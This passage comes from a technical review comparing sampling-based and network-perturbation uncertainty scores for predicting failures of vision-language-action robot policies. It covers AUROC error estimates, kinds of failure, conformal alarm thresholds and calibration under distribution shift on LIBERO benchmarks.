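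Starting positions within a LIBERO task also differ very little. When Keller and colleagues changed the camera images, scenes or instructions for policies trained on all ten tasks, VFD's within-task AUROC rose to 0.75. But this test mixed conditions with very different success rates (0% with the wrist camera blacked out, 13% with heavily reworded instructions and 79% without changes), so a score that only distinguished the kinds of change could still get a high AUROC. Lee and Har avoid this by computing a separate AUROC for each type of shift.

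### Does task mix favour perturbation?

Of the three, task mix could most plausibly make one kind of score look better than the other when it isn't, because the two may differ in how well they separate hard tasks from easy ones. Before the extra demonstrations, the policy's sampled actions spread more widely on the seven untrained tasks, and ACE's ranking of the tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by demonstration count. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82.

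VFD compares two networks, so it is closer to a perturbation score than to a sampling score. If PFD also detects poorly covered tasks, as VFD does, it could beat sampling on a pooled suite without giving better warnings during an attempt. The analogy is limited because VFD here compares separately trained policies. The ordinary LIBERO tasks also have 50 demonstrations each, so the tasks in Lee and Har's suites probably differ in how much the shift disrupts them rather than in how many demonstrations the policy was trained on.

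Lee and Har's real-robot test used a single task, so task mix cannot explain PFD's lead over sampled variance there, though the test is small.

### How far could chance move the AUROC?

On the Spatial suite with changed objects, π0.5 succeeded in 97.8% of 500 rollouts, which leaves 11 failures. The AUROC is the share of successes that a failure outranks, averaged over those 11 failures. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 1/11, or about 0.09, which is more than PFD's lead of 0.070 over sampling on this suite.

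A standard approximation gives the sampling error of an AUROC of A, with n_f failures and n_s successes:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_f − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_f × n_s)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random failures both outrank one success, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one failure outranks two random successes. On this suite, the standard error is about 0.05 for PFD's score of 0.947 and about 0.07 for sampling's 0.877. The 489 successes do little to reduce these errors because the small number of failures limits the precision.

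Lee and Har give no intervals, but the same formula provides rough standard errors for PFD's lead in several of their tests:

| Test | Failures | Successes | PFD's lead over sampling | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, object shift | 11 | 489 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Object, object shift | 32 | 468 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Goal, position shift | 336 | 164 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Object, position shift | 395 | 105 | 0.156 | 0.043 |
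| Real robot, black cup | 20 | 30 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

The last column treats the errors of the two scores as independent, but an odd rollout often affects both scores in the same way, so the true errors are probably smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the first error in the column would be about 0.06. Even then, the results from the first suite or the real robot aren't enough on their own to establish a lead. The results from the Object suite with moved objects are enough, because the lead there is more than three standard errors.

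Chance adds error to both scores without favouring either, so it is a poor explanation for a lead in all twelve suites, but it makes the size of that lead less certain. The Object suite with moved objects and the Goal suite with changed surroundings, where the lead is 0.138, account for almost half of the total lead. The average lead in the other ten suites is 0.033, and the median over all twelve is about the same.

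The formula also treats the rollouts as independent, but they come from only ten tasks per suite. If all 11 failures in the Spatial suite came from one task, the AUROC would mostly compare that task with the other nine. Another 500 rollouts of the same tasks would not show whether the result holds for new tasks.

Scores can also vary between training runs, which more rollouts of one policy cannot show. Across Keller and colleagues' three training seeds, ACE's rank correlation with task success had a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Lee and Har's simulated comparison uses only one π0.5 policy, so a differently trained copy might give a noticeably different lead.

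### A cleaner test

Lee and Har could make a better comparison mostly from their existing rollouts. To remove the length advantage, they could cut the failed rollout in each pair to the length of the successful one. If the success ended after 15 calls, only the first 15 calls of the failure would count. Pure noise would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The cut discards late warnings, but a timer is a simple alternative at that stage, and the comparison should include its results too.

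To control for task mix, they could compute the AUROC within each task and average over the tasks that have both failures and successes. This need not reduce precision much. With 28 failures and 22 successes in a task, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.054. Averaging ten such tasks reduces it to about 0.017, roughly the same as for a pooled suite. Keller and colleagues also recommend comparing against a reference score based only on how well the demonstrations cover each task. For π0.5, the task's failure rate in the other rollouts might be a more useful reference, since a pooled AUROC no higher than that reference's gives no evidence that the uncertainty score can warn of failure in individual attempts.

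Confidence intervals for one score's lead over the other should come from resampling tasks, then rollouts within each task, and computing both scores on each resampled set. This accounts for the errors the two scores share and for the small number of tasks.

Running the policy several times from each starting position, as Keller and colleagues did, would require new rollouts but would separate difficult starts from bad luck during execution. Suites with few failures also need many more rollouts. At a success rate of 97.8%, collecting 100 failures would take about 4,500 rollouts, nine times as many as Lee and Har ran.

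## Which failures does each signal catch, and which does it miss?

An AUROC over all failures is an average over different kinds of failure. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the failed rollouts, and AUROCᵢ compares only those failures with the successes, then

AUROC = Σᵢ pᵢ × AUROCᵢ

Suppose the robot loses control of an object in 70% of failures, and both scores have an AUROC of 0.95 on these. In the other 30%, the policy confidently does the wrong thing. If the sampling score ranks these confident errors no better than chance, its overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If PFD, the perturbation score, reaches 0.67 on them, its overall AUROC is 0.866. These invented figures almost reproduce the averages in Lee and Har's revision (0.814 and 0.866), so PFD's entire lead could come from a minority of failures. If confident errors made up 70% of failures instead, the lead would grow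 from 0.05 to 0.12.

The mix of failures varies a lot, even for one policy. *APT* (2026), which proposes a way to pretrain the action head, tested π0.5 in 20 trials that chained several tasks. All 20 failed because the policy did not follow the instruction. In 12, it got the task wrong, for example by carrying out the wrong subtask, and in 8 it got the target wrong. By contrast, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compares policies on a real robot arm, found that π0.5 had the lowest rate of failures from misreading the scene or task, but a relatively high rate of failures in carrying out the movement.

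### Loss of control after a slip

When an object slips or the arm hits something, the robot ends up in a state that few demonstrations cover. The action head has to extrapolate, so different starting noise should lead to different actions. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* plots this for π0.5. The sampled actions end in a tight cluster when the arm approaches a mug normally, but scatter widely after unexpected collisions or jitter.

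In one of the paper's case studies, a robot grasps a pitcher and makes steady progress until the pitcher slips from the gripper at around the 21st chunk. The uncertainty score then rises sharply, and the alarm follows several chunks later, too late to prevent the slip but early enough to stop the arm or start a recovery. The score measures how much a single path from noise to action bends, which is only a proxy for the spread of sampled actions. Its rank correlation with that spread ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across twelve combinations of policy and benchmark, so sampled actions would probably have spread out here too.

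The perturbation score should also rise, since training hardly constrains the policy in such a state. The revised Lee and Har paper shows a related case, in which π0.5 opens a drawer but then fails to grasp a bowl whose appearance has changed. The PFD score crosses its alarm level before the rollout ends. The paper plots only PFD for this rollout, so the example does not show whether a sampling score would have raised an alarm earlier, later or not at all.

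A policy can behave erratically even when its samples at each call are nearly identical, because consecutive calls can produce conflicting plans. In the box-closing task from Agia and colleagues, sampled variance missed most of the failures that STAC caught by comparing consecutive plans. Like sampled variance, PFD compares actions within one call, so it might miss the same failures.

### Confident wrong actions

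Sampling is likely to do worst when the action head receives a clear but wrong encoding. In another case from *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, the policy is told to turn off a burner but misreads the instruction and turns on a different one. The path from noise to action hardly bends, so the uncertainty score stays low. According to the paper, the error comes from the backbone, and drawing new actions from the head would probably not correct it.

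The first version of Lee and Har's paper has the clearest example of the two signals diverging. In one rollout of a plate task from the Goal suite with changed surroundings, the sampling score stays low while the activation-noise score rises. Activation noise outperforms sampling by a large margin across that suite, so the rollout may be typical, but Lee and Har may also have picked it because it shows the difference so well.

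Their revision has an example that looks similar but is weaker evidence. On the Spatial suite with moved objects, π0.5 picks up the bowl correctly and puts it down where the plate stood during training, and PFD crosses its alarm level. But sampling separates failures from successes almost as well as PFD on this suite, so if such misplacements are common there, the sampled actions must usually spread out at some point too. This could happen after the mistake, because demonstrations end when the task is done, and a policy that has released the bowl in the wrong place is in a situation its training data didn't cover.

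Whether an alarm comes "before the failure" therefore depends on when the failure is said to occur. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) dates a failure from the first obvious mistake, or from the point where progress has stalled so badly that someone needs to intervene. Lee and Har's example instead marks the final timestep as the failure, so the alarm could come when the bowl is already in the wrong place. On this suite, alarms came on average 63% of the way through the detected failures for sampling and 69% for PFD, but these averages don't show whether the alarms came before or after the mistake.

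Agia and colleagues argue that catching a consistent failure is less urgent than catching an erratic one, because erratic movements can knock things over or cause collisions. That is reasonable for a misplaced bowl, but less so for a burner the robot has just turned on by mistake.

### When can perturbing the backbone expose a wrong reading?

Suppose the backbone's encoding contains a number m for how strongly it favours the left burner over the right one, and the head turns the left knob whenever m is positive. Sampling leaves m unchanged, so every draw turns the left knob. Perturbing the backbone shifts m by a random amount, say with standard deviation s. With four independently perturbed copies, the chance that at least one of them turns the right knob is

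1 − Φ(m/s)⁴

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The chance is 77% if m is half of s, 50% if m equals s, 9% if m is twice s and 0.5% if it is three times s. Perturbation therefore exposes a wrong reading only if the reading is weak.

The perturbation score doesn't depend on which burner is correct, so a weak reading raises it just as much when the reading is right as when it is wrong. The score therefore helps only if wrong readings tend to be weaker than right ones. Because PFD's random matrices stay fixed, four copies that share a wrong reading at one call will probably still share it at the next if the scene has hardly changed.

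Vision-language models provide some evidence that confident errors can be sensitive to small changes in the input. In the opening example of *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images calls a bag a pouch. Repeated sampling gives "pouch" every time, but after small changes to the image, the answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

Ta and colleagues then tested the idea on ambiguous images that the model Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. They projected the encoding of each part of an image onto the model's vocabulary and measured how concentrated the result was. The sampled answers varied when the encoding was diffuse. When it was concentrated, the answers mostly agreed despite being wrong, and varied only after the researchers perturbed the image.

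This closely resembles the burner problem, but it differs from a test of PFD in two ways. Ta and colleagues perturb the image instead of the network. Their test also includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much the same changes would affect right ones. They report that their full method gives more reliable uncertainty estimates than earlier methods across five models and five datasets, which suggests that right answers are more stable overall.

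They also found that the type of perturbation affects what the spread means. When they varied both the image and the wording of the question, the answers grouped mainly by wording. In π0.5, PFD perturbs backbone layers that process the images and the instruction together, so we can't tell from a high score whether the copies processed the images or the instruction differently.

### Memorised behaviour

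Zhou and colleagues describe behaviour that may be too ingrained for either signal to catch. The policy reached for the bottle of salad dressing when it was missing, picked up alphabet soup that had replaced it, and ignored a nonsense instruction. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove as separate tasks, but when one instruction asked for both, it consistently failed and replayed fragments of familiar motions.

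Zhou and colleagues did not compute uncertainty scores, but Keller and colleagues tested similar changes with VFD, the disagreement between two separately trained policies. They changed the scene or instruction at step 100 of a rollout and compared the next 50 steps with the same steps of an unchanged run. An AUROC of 1 here means that the score always rises after the change, whether or not the robot fails:

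| Change during the rollout | VFD | Coverage score for the instruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Target object removed | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Switch to another task's instruction | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Instruction negated ("do not") | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The coverage score measures how far the instruction is from those in the training demonstrations. It always detects the negated instruction, so the wording is clearly unfamiliar to the policy, yet the two policies' actions hardly differ. An error that two separately trained policies share is probably also hard to expose with a small random change to one of them.

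The first row is more encouraging for perturbation because disagreement clearly rises when the target disappears. Reaching for a missing object may therefore be less ingrained than it looks. But this test used only two starting positions per task, and two trained policies may differ in ways that a policy and its perturbed copies do not.

A policy can also get stuck repeating a failed attempt. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a score for how consistent the actions are with a score for how unusual the network's encoding is. The encoding score tended to catch more failures in tasks where the policy retried endlessly or fell back on default actions that did not fit the scene. Neither score is the sampling or perturbation score, but the result suggests that consistent actions are a poor sign of success in such loops.

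Evidence on both signals is especially limited for misread instructions, which accounted for all 20 of π0.5's failures in *APT*. Lee and Har's three types of shift all leave the instruction unchanged, so their AUROCs provide little information about this kind of failure.

### Familiar objects in new places

Both signals are weak on the Object suite with moved objects, where sampling is slightly worse than chance and perturbation is only somewhat better in both versions of Lee and Har's paper.

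Two effects of memorised behaviour could together explain an AUROC below 0.5. If the policy reaches for an object's old position in every draw and every perturbed copy, failed rollouts will have low uncertainty scores. Successful rollouts might also have unusually high scores, because the policy can only succeed by departing from the memorised motion, and its actions may vary more while it adjusts.

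Comparing both groups with successful rollouts from the original layout would help separate the two effects. Under the first, failed rollouts should score about as low as those original-layout successes, while under the second, successful rollouts with moved objects should score higher than them. Differences between the suite's ten tasks could also contribute.

Keller and colleagues' results with SmolVLA suggest that a policy's internal response to a moved object can be small compared with the resulting drop in success. Their changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, but VFD separated scenes with the target moved by 10 cm from the original scenes with an AUROC of only 0.69. The AUROC was 0.82 when the only change was a single typo in an instruction word that did not name an object.

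The signals can still detect failures under a position shift, as the high AUROCs on the Spatial suite show. Detection probably depends on whether the policy's actions change at some point in response to new images showing that its movement no longer fits the scene. Lee and Har's averages do not explain why this would happen more often in one suite than in the other.

### Errors of a few millimetres

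*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* reports that most of the failures its score missed were either confident wrong actions or precision failures. In a precision failure, a tiny error can make a task fail, such as pressing a small microwave button or placing a lid on a blender, but the change in the path is too small to stand out from ordinary noise.

The same problem would affect Lee and Har's scores. Suppose the sampled positions have a standard deviation of 2 cm (a variance of 4 cm²) while the arm crosses open space, and 3 mm (0.09 cm²) while it presses a button that tolerates an error of only 2 mm. The rollout score is the highest moving average, so it reflects the harmless spread in open space and ignores the spread at the button, which can cause a failure. PFD has the same weakness because it uses the same formula. Both scores would also miss an error shared by every draw and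 every copy, such as all of them landing 3 mm to the left of the button, because there would be no spread to measure.

*LM-X* (2026) describes a policy that learns to predict the variance of its own actions, and a warning that appears when this variance rises suddenly, not whenever it is high. When the robot inserts a part, the warning appears as it commits to the insertion, where small position errors matter most, and clears once the tip is in place. So a policy can learn where precision matters, but the insertion succeeded, so the warning marked a delicate step rather than a failure.

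An engineer could also look for sudden increases in sampled variance or in the PFD score. This would avoid comparing a button press with a movement through open space, but it wouldn't help if the spread shrinks during the press, as it does in the example above.

### High scores in successful rollouts

Sampled variance rises when a policy has several good options. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* shows this for π0.5 in a task with six obstacles, where the sampled action chunks stay close together on clear stretches and spread out where the arm can take different routes. Sampled actions also differ just before an ordinary grasp, over whether and when to close the gripper, and almost every manipulation task includes such a moment. In some tasks, such as PushT, the effect is large enough to ruin a detector.

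PFD has the same problem whenever its copies turn the same starting noise into different options, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

Harmless novelty is a more likely source of false alarms for the perturbation score, because an unfamiliar image may make the network more sensitive without making the robot fail. Keller and colleagues added mild noise to both camera images and saw no drop in success. Their coverage score for the wrist camera, which measures unfamiliarity, still separated noisy from clean images with an AUROC of 0.82. VFD, which measures disagreement between policies, rose only slightly (AUROC 0.59). They did not test PFD or activation noise, which might react more strongly or more weakly.

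Lee and Har's AUROCs don't show whether an alarm level set on the original objects would still work after a shift. If a shift doubled the PFD score in every rollout, the AUROCs would not change, but the alarm could stop many successful rollouts.

Some alarms in successful rollouts coincide with real trouble. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* found that many of its false alarms occurred when the robot needed several attempts to pick up a fallen object or paused to find its target. The simulator checks only the final state, so it counts these rollouts as successes. Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on how often the policy recovers. On the SO-101 arm, the recovery rate was 6.45% for ACT, a small imitation-learning policy, and 3.23% for SmolVLA, so an operator who stepped in after a slip would rarely interrupt a policy that was going to recover.

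The simulator's success check also makes the opposite error in a few rollouts, recording a failure when the robot completed the task. A low uncertainty score is then correct but counts as a missed failure.

### How well supported is each prediction?

No published study seems to compare the two signals separately for each kind of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* labels failures as problems with grasping, placement or progress, but uses a detector trained on the policy's internal encodings. Lee and Har could add such labels to their failed rollouts and compute an AUROC for each kind of failure against the same set of successful rollouts.

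Until then, much of the evidence consists of single rollouts, which show that a signal can behave a certain way but not how often. In the table, "measured" means a test over many rollouts, "illustrated" means one or a few cases, and "predicted" means the entry is inferred only from how the score works or from results with other scores. An asterisk marks cases that used the bending of the path from noise to action instead of sampled variance.

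| Situation | Sampling score | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: loss of control after a slip or failed grasp | Rises (illustrated*) | Rises (illustrated) |
| Failure: conflicting plans from one call to the next | Often stays low (measured in one task) | May stay low (predicted) |
| Failure: wrong reading of the scene that small changes can reverse | Stays low (illustrated) | Rises (illustrated with activation noise) |
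| Failure: wrong reading that small changes do not reverse | Stays low (predicted) | Stays low (predicted) |
| Failure: familiar objects in new places, Object suite | No better than chance (measured) | Slightly better than chance (measured) |
| Failure: endless retries of the same movement | May stay low (predicted) | May stay low (predicted) |
| Failure: error of a few millimetres | Stays low (illustrated*) | Stays low (predicted) |
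| Success: several valid options | Rises (measured) | May rise (predicted) |
| Success: harmless change in the images | May rise (predicted) | May rise (predicted) |
| Success: the robot corrects its own mistake | Rises (illustrated*) | Rises (predicted) |

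## Does an alarm threshold set on familiar tasks hold under shift?

An alarm threshold set on familiar tasks limits false alarms only while the robot stays in familiar conditions. Lee and Har nevertheless apply their LIBERO threshold unchanged to the shifted LIBERO-PRO suites. PFD still has the best average result of the five methods they compare, but sampling does as well or better in a third of the suites.

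Researchers call a score "calibrated" in at least three senses:

- **Controlled false alarms:** at most a chosen share of successful rollouts, say 5%, sets off the alarm.
- **Agreement with success rates:** tasks or scenes with higher scores have lower success rates. The rank correlations between uncertainty and task success in earlier sections test this.
- **A probability:** of all the rollouts with a predicted failure risk of 30%, about 30% fail.

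Lee and Har set their threshold to control false alarms. Neither sampled variance nor the PFD score is a probability, so a variance of 0.02 does not mean a 2% risk of failure.

### From a score to a probability of failure

A policy can be uncertain about actions that do not affect the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who open and close the gripper at random while the hand is empty. A policy that copies them may be very uncertain about the gripper without being any more likely to fail. An engineer therefore needs rollouts with known outcomes, including failures, to find out how much risk a given uncertainty score implies.

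The simplest approach is to fit a curve to those outcomes. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, use Platt scaling, which has two parameters, α and β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β))

With α = 2 and β = 3, a score u of 0.5 gives an 88% chance of success and a score of 2.5 gives 12%. The curve doesn't change the order of the rollouts, so the AUROC stays the same. Huang and colleagues compute u from how well the successful demonstrations cover the policy's internal encoding, but the same formula would work for sampled variance or PFD.

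A predictor can have a low calibration error without separating successful rollouts from failed ones. For π0.5 on LIBERO, Huang and colleagues included a predictor that gives every rollout the same probability of success, the average success rate. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, was 0.017, compared with 0.062 for their own method. But its AUROC was 0.5, which is chance level, compared with 0.876 for their method. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions, so a lower score is better. It was 0.094 for the constant predictor and 0.068 for their method.

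This advantage did not clearly carry over to their real robot. The Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate would have given 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those rates are known only after the rollouts, but the comparison suggests that the predicted probabilities contained little information about individual rollouts.

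Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal-difference training to teach a small network to update the probability during the rollout. This pushes each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the final outcome, whereas ordinary training pushes every prediction towards the outcome. If a rollout goes well for 40 steps and then fails by bad luck, the failure therefore has less effect on the predictions for its early steps, which resemble the early steps of many successful rollouts.

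The test used OpenVLA's action probabilities on LIBERO-10 tasks that the network had not trained on. The Brier score was 0.197, compared with 0.206 for ordinary training and 0.273 for the best simple average of the probabilities or their entropy. The training method mattered much more on a real WidowX arm, where the score was 0.192, compared with 0.344 for ordinary training. The LIBERO-10 network also reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the simple average was near chance. Fitting a curve to the average could not have produced that gain, because it would keep the rollouts in the same order. The network must have found a pattern in the sequence of probabilities that the average discards. A sequence of sampled variances or PFD scores might contain such a pattern too, but these tests gave the network only action probabilities or hidden features.

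Shift can make a fitted probability wrong even if the detector works exactly as before. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* uses Bayes' rule to compute the chance that an alarm is correct:

P(failure | alarm) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·a)

Here r is the policy's failure rate, d is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and a is the share of successes that set it off. If d is 80% and a is 5%, an alarm is correct 44% of the time on the ordinary LIBERO-10 suite, where π0.5 fails in 4.6% of rollouts, and 98% of the time on the Object suite with moved objects, where π0.5 fails in 79%.

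Huang and colleagues refit their curve for each shifted suite before testing on it. Their low calibration error for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO (0.020) therefore shows that the score is still useful after recalibration. It doesn't show that a curve fitted on familiar tasks transfers.

### Setting the alarm level from successful rollouts

Split conformal calibration needs no labelled failures. For each LIBERO suite, Lee and Har collect 50 successful rollouts without added shifts, five per task, and find the highest score each one reaches. They sort these 50 maxima and set the alarm level to the k-th smallest, where

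k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, n is the number of rollouts and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With n = 50 and α = 0.05, the product is 48.45, so k is 49 and the alarm level is the second-highest of the 50 rollout maxima.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* derives the same kind of limit for robot rollouts, assuming no distribution shift.

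On the real arm, Lee and Har had only 20 successful rollouts for setting the alarm level. The level is therefore the highest of the 20 rollout maxima, and the false-alarm rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 rollouts, even the highest maximum would be too low to guarantee a rate of 5%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control (2022)* points out that a single set may give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α. For 50 independent rollouts and α = 0.05, this happens 28% of the time, and the true rate exceeds 10% about 3% of the time. With 20 rollouts, these figures rise to 36% and 12%. To reduce the influence of any one selection, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures (2026)* averages thresholds computed from 32 random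 halves of the calibration rollouts.

The limit is also an average over tasks. If all the false alarms came from one of a suite's ten tasks, an overall rate of 3.9% would mean 39% in that task.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* set ACE's alarm thresholds to allow a 10% false-alarm rate. ACE then caught 85% of π0.5's failures on LIBERO but only 30% on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks.

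### What happens to the limit under shift

The argument that a new success is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration rollouts fails if new successes tend to score higher than those rollouts. Suppose the maximum scores of successes on familiar tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alarm level is about 0.96. If a shift adds 0.2 to every score, 24% of successes will set off the alarm. If the shift lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer but the alarm misses more failures.

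A new object or background can cause shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* also lists changes in operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift, so a threshold can become outdated while the robot keeps doing the same task.

Römer and colleagues provide some evidence of how far the false-alarm rate can drift. On test rollouts that included shifted conditions, FIPER flagged 13% of successes with a constant conformal threshold and 16% with a time-varying one, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10% (mean 5.5%). Shift may not be the only reason for the excess. They trained FIPER's check for unfamiliar observations on the same successful rollouts used for calibration, which strictly breaks the guarantee. The real tasks also had only ten calibration rollouts each, and a threshold no higher than the largest of the ten rollouts' maxima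 cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tests thresholds more directly, using its own trained detector. Conformal thresholds based on rollout maxima kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57% to 71% of 14 runs on familiar tasks, depending on the limit. On new tasks, they did so in at most 21% of runs. The guarantee allows individual thresholds to exceed the limit, so the misses on familiar tasks are unsurprising, but the drop on new tasks is too large to explain this way.

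The paper proposes a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and catches a required share of failures before they happen. If the calibration data do not support such a threshold, the method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, and these may have been the hardest. In the runs that did return a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of cases. The method also needs failures labelled with their start times. Nobody seems to have applied it to sampled variance or PFD.

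A score that ranks steps well can still trigger frequent warnings, even without shift. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations. In failed rollouts with part of the camera image covered, the probe separated the last steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They then set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from rollouts with unaltered images. Those same rollouts averaged 3.32 separate warnings each. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images.

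An alarm threshold set at a percentile of step scores limits the share of steps that exceed it, but not the share of rollouts that contain an alarm. If each call had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 54% of successful rollouts with 15 calls would contain at least one false alarm. Lee and Har avoid this by using each rollout's maximum score.

### Balanced accuracy with the transferred thresholds

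Lee and Har report balanced accuracy and detection time for these thresholds. Detection time is how far through a rollout the alarm sounds, averaged over the failures that a method catches:

| Method | Balanced accuracy, simulation | Balanced accuracy, real robot | Detection time, simulation | Detection time, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.760 | 0.825 | 56% | 51% |
| Sampled variance | 0.712 | 0.800 | 49% | 48% |
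| ACE | 0.706 | 0.725 | 57% | 33% |
| RND | 0.630 | 0.908 | 68% | 60% |

PFD's average lead over sampling in simulation is 0.048, about the same as its lead in AUROC, but it is less consistent. Sampling has the higher balanced accuracy in four of the twelve suites:

| Suite | Sampled variance | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Object, environment shift | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Goal, object shift | 0.796 | 0.750 |
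| LIBERO-10, object shift | 0.738 | 0.689 |
| LIBERO-10, position shift | 0.668 | 0.665 |

PFD ranks rollouts better in all four, so its alarm threshold must be less well placed there. On the real robot, its lead of 0.025 amounts to catching one more of the 20 failures.

ACE has a higher average AUROC than sampled variance but a slightly lower balanced accuracy. We can roughly estimate how much of each method's accuracy is lost through the choice of alarm level. If the scores of failures and successes in each suite followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible alarm levels would give average balanced accuracies of about 0.79 for PFD, 0.78 for ACE and 0.74 for sampled variance. With the transferred levels, PFD and sampled variance each fall about 0.03 short of these values, and ACE falls about 0.07 short. Some of this loss is intentional, because keeping false alarms low means missing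 some failures.

The Object suite with changed objects is an extreme case, where ACE has an AUROC of 0.848 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.537. One possible reason is that entropy from five samples has a low maximum. If two of the 50 calibration successes come close to that maximum, the alarm threshold does too, and few failures can exceed it.

Balanced accuracy can also hide very different false-alarm rates. On the Spatial suite with changed objects, PFD has a balanced accuracy of 0.905, with 11 failures and 489 successes. Only three combinations fit these numbers:

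| Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 11 | about 4 | 69% |
| 10 of 11 | about 48 | 17% |
| 11 of 11 | about 93 | 11% |

In the first case, the false-alarm rate is under 1%, well within the 5% limit. In the last, it is 19%, and an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Lee and Har report only the balanced accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show which case occurred. Reporting the two rates separately would show this.

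### How early the alarms come

On average, sampling detects failures 49% of the way through the rollout and PFD 56%. These averages cover different suites, because Lee and Har exclude a method's result on any suite where it catches fewer than 40% of failures or raises false alarms on more than 60% of successes. This removes two suites for sampling and none for PFD. The exclusions do not explain why sampling is earlier, since PFD still averages 57% on the ten suites that count for both. Sampling is earlier on eight of those ten. In a rollout of 28 calls, the gap is about two calls, or one second of robot time.

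Part of this gap could still arise because the methods catch different failures. If PFD catches some late failures that sampling misses, its average detection time rises, even though catching them is better than missing them.

A bad threshold can also easily produce early alarms. On the Object suite with changed surroundings, RND's average detection time was 3.57%, the first of 28 calls, so every failure it caught had set off the alarm before the robot carried out any action. Its balanced accuracy was 0.508, and it was probably reacting to the new scene. Römer and colleagues balance speed against accuracy by giving less credit for late alarms, so a failure caught halfway through the time limit counts half. In their tests, ACE scored 0.63 on this measure, with alarms at 25% of the time limit, and STAC scored 0.57, with alarms at 42%.

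A score can rank whole rollouts well without rising just before a failure. Mahato and Ren tested a form of action disagreement for this by making small random changes to the camera image, sampling OpenVLA's actions and computing their variance. Within failed rollouts, this variance separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than chance. They changed the image instead of the network, so PFD might do better, but the same test would be useful for both of Lee and Har's scores.

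### Constant levels, time-varying bands and cumulative sums

Lee and Har use one alarm level for the whole rollout, so the most uncertain phase of a successful rollout determines the level for every other phase. Suppose scores are normally around 1 while the arm approaches an object and 4 while it grasps. The alarm level has to be above 4, so a rise to 3 during the approach does not trigger the alarm.

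A time-varying band can catch that rise. Functional conformal prediction averages the scores of successful calibration rollouts at each call, then adds a margin that can vary over time and is wide enough that most successful rollouts stay below the band throughout. *SAFECAST (2026)*, a failure detector for shifted conditions, sets its threshold this way. In the FIPER tests, such a band caught more failures than a constant threshold, with only slightly more false alarms.

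The band depends on the robot keeping to its usual schedule. If a successful robot normally grasps at call 8 but a shift delays the grasp to call 12, the band may have dropped by then, and the score's normal rise during the grasp would set off a false alarm. Lee and Har chose a constant level because shifts can change how fast a task progresses.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* raises a further objection about long rollouts. Successful rollouts end early, so a band has no real data for the calls after the longest calibration success. Engineers usually fill the gap by repeating each rollout's last score up to the time limit, which makes the band flat there. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the longest of 50 successes lasted 38 or 39 calls on average, while the limit for the long tasks was 52. About 53% of failed rollouts outlasted the longest success, and 16% of all calls in failed rollouts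 fell in the part without real data. On the shorter suites, this part usually contained no calls.

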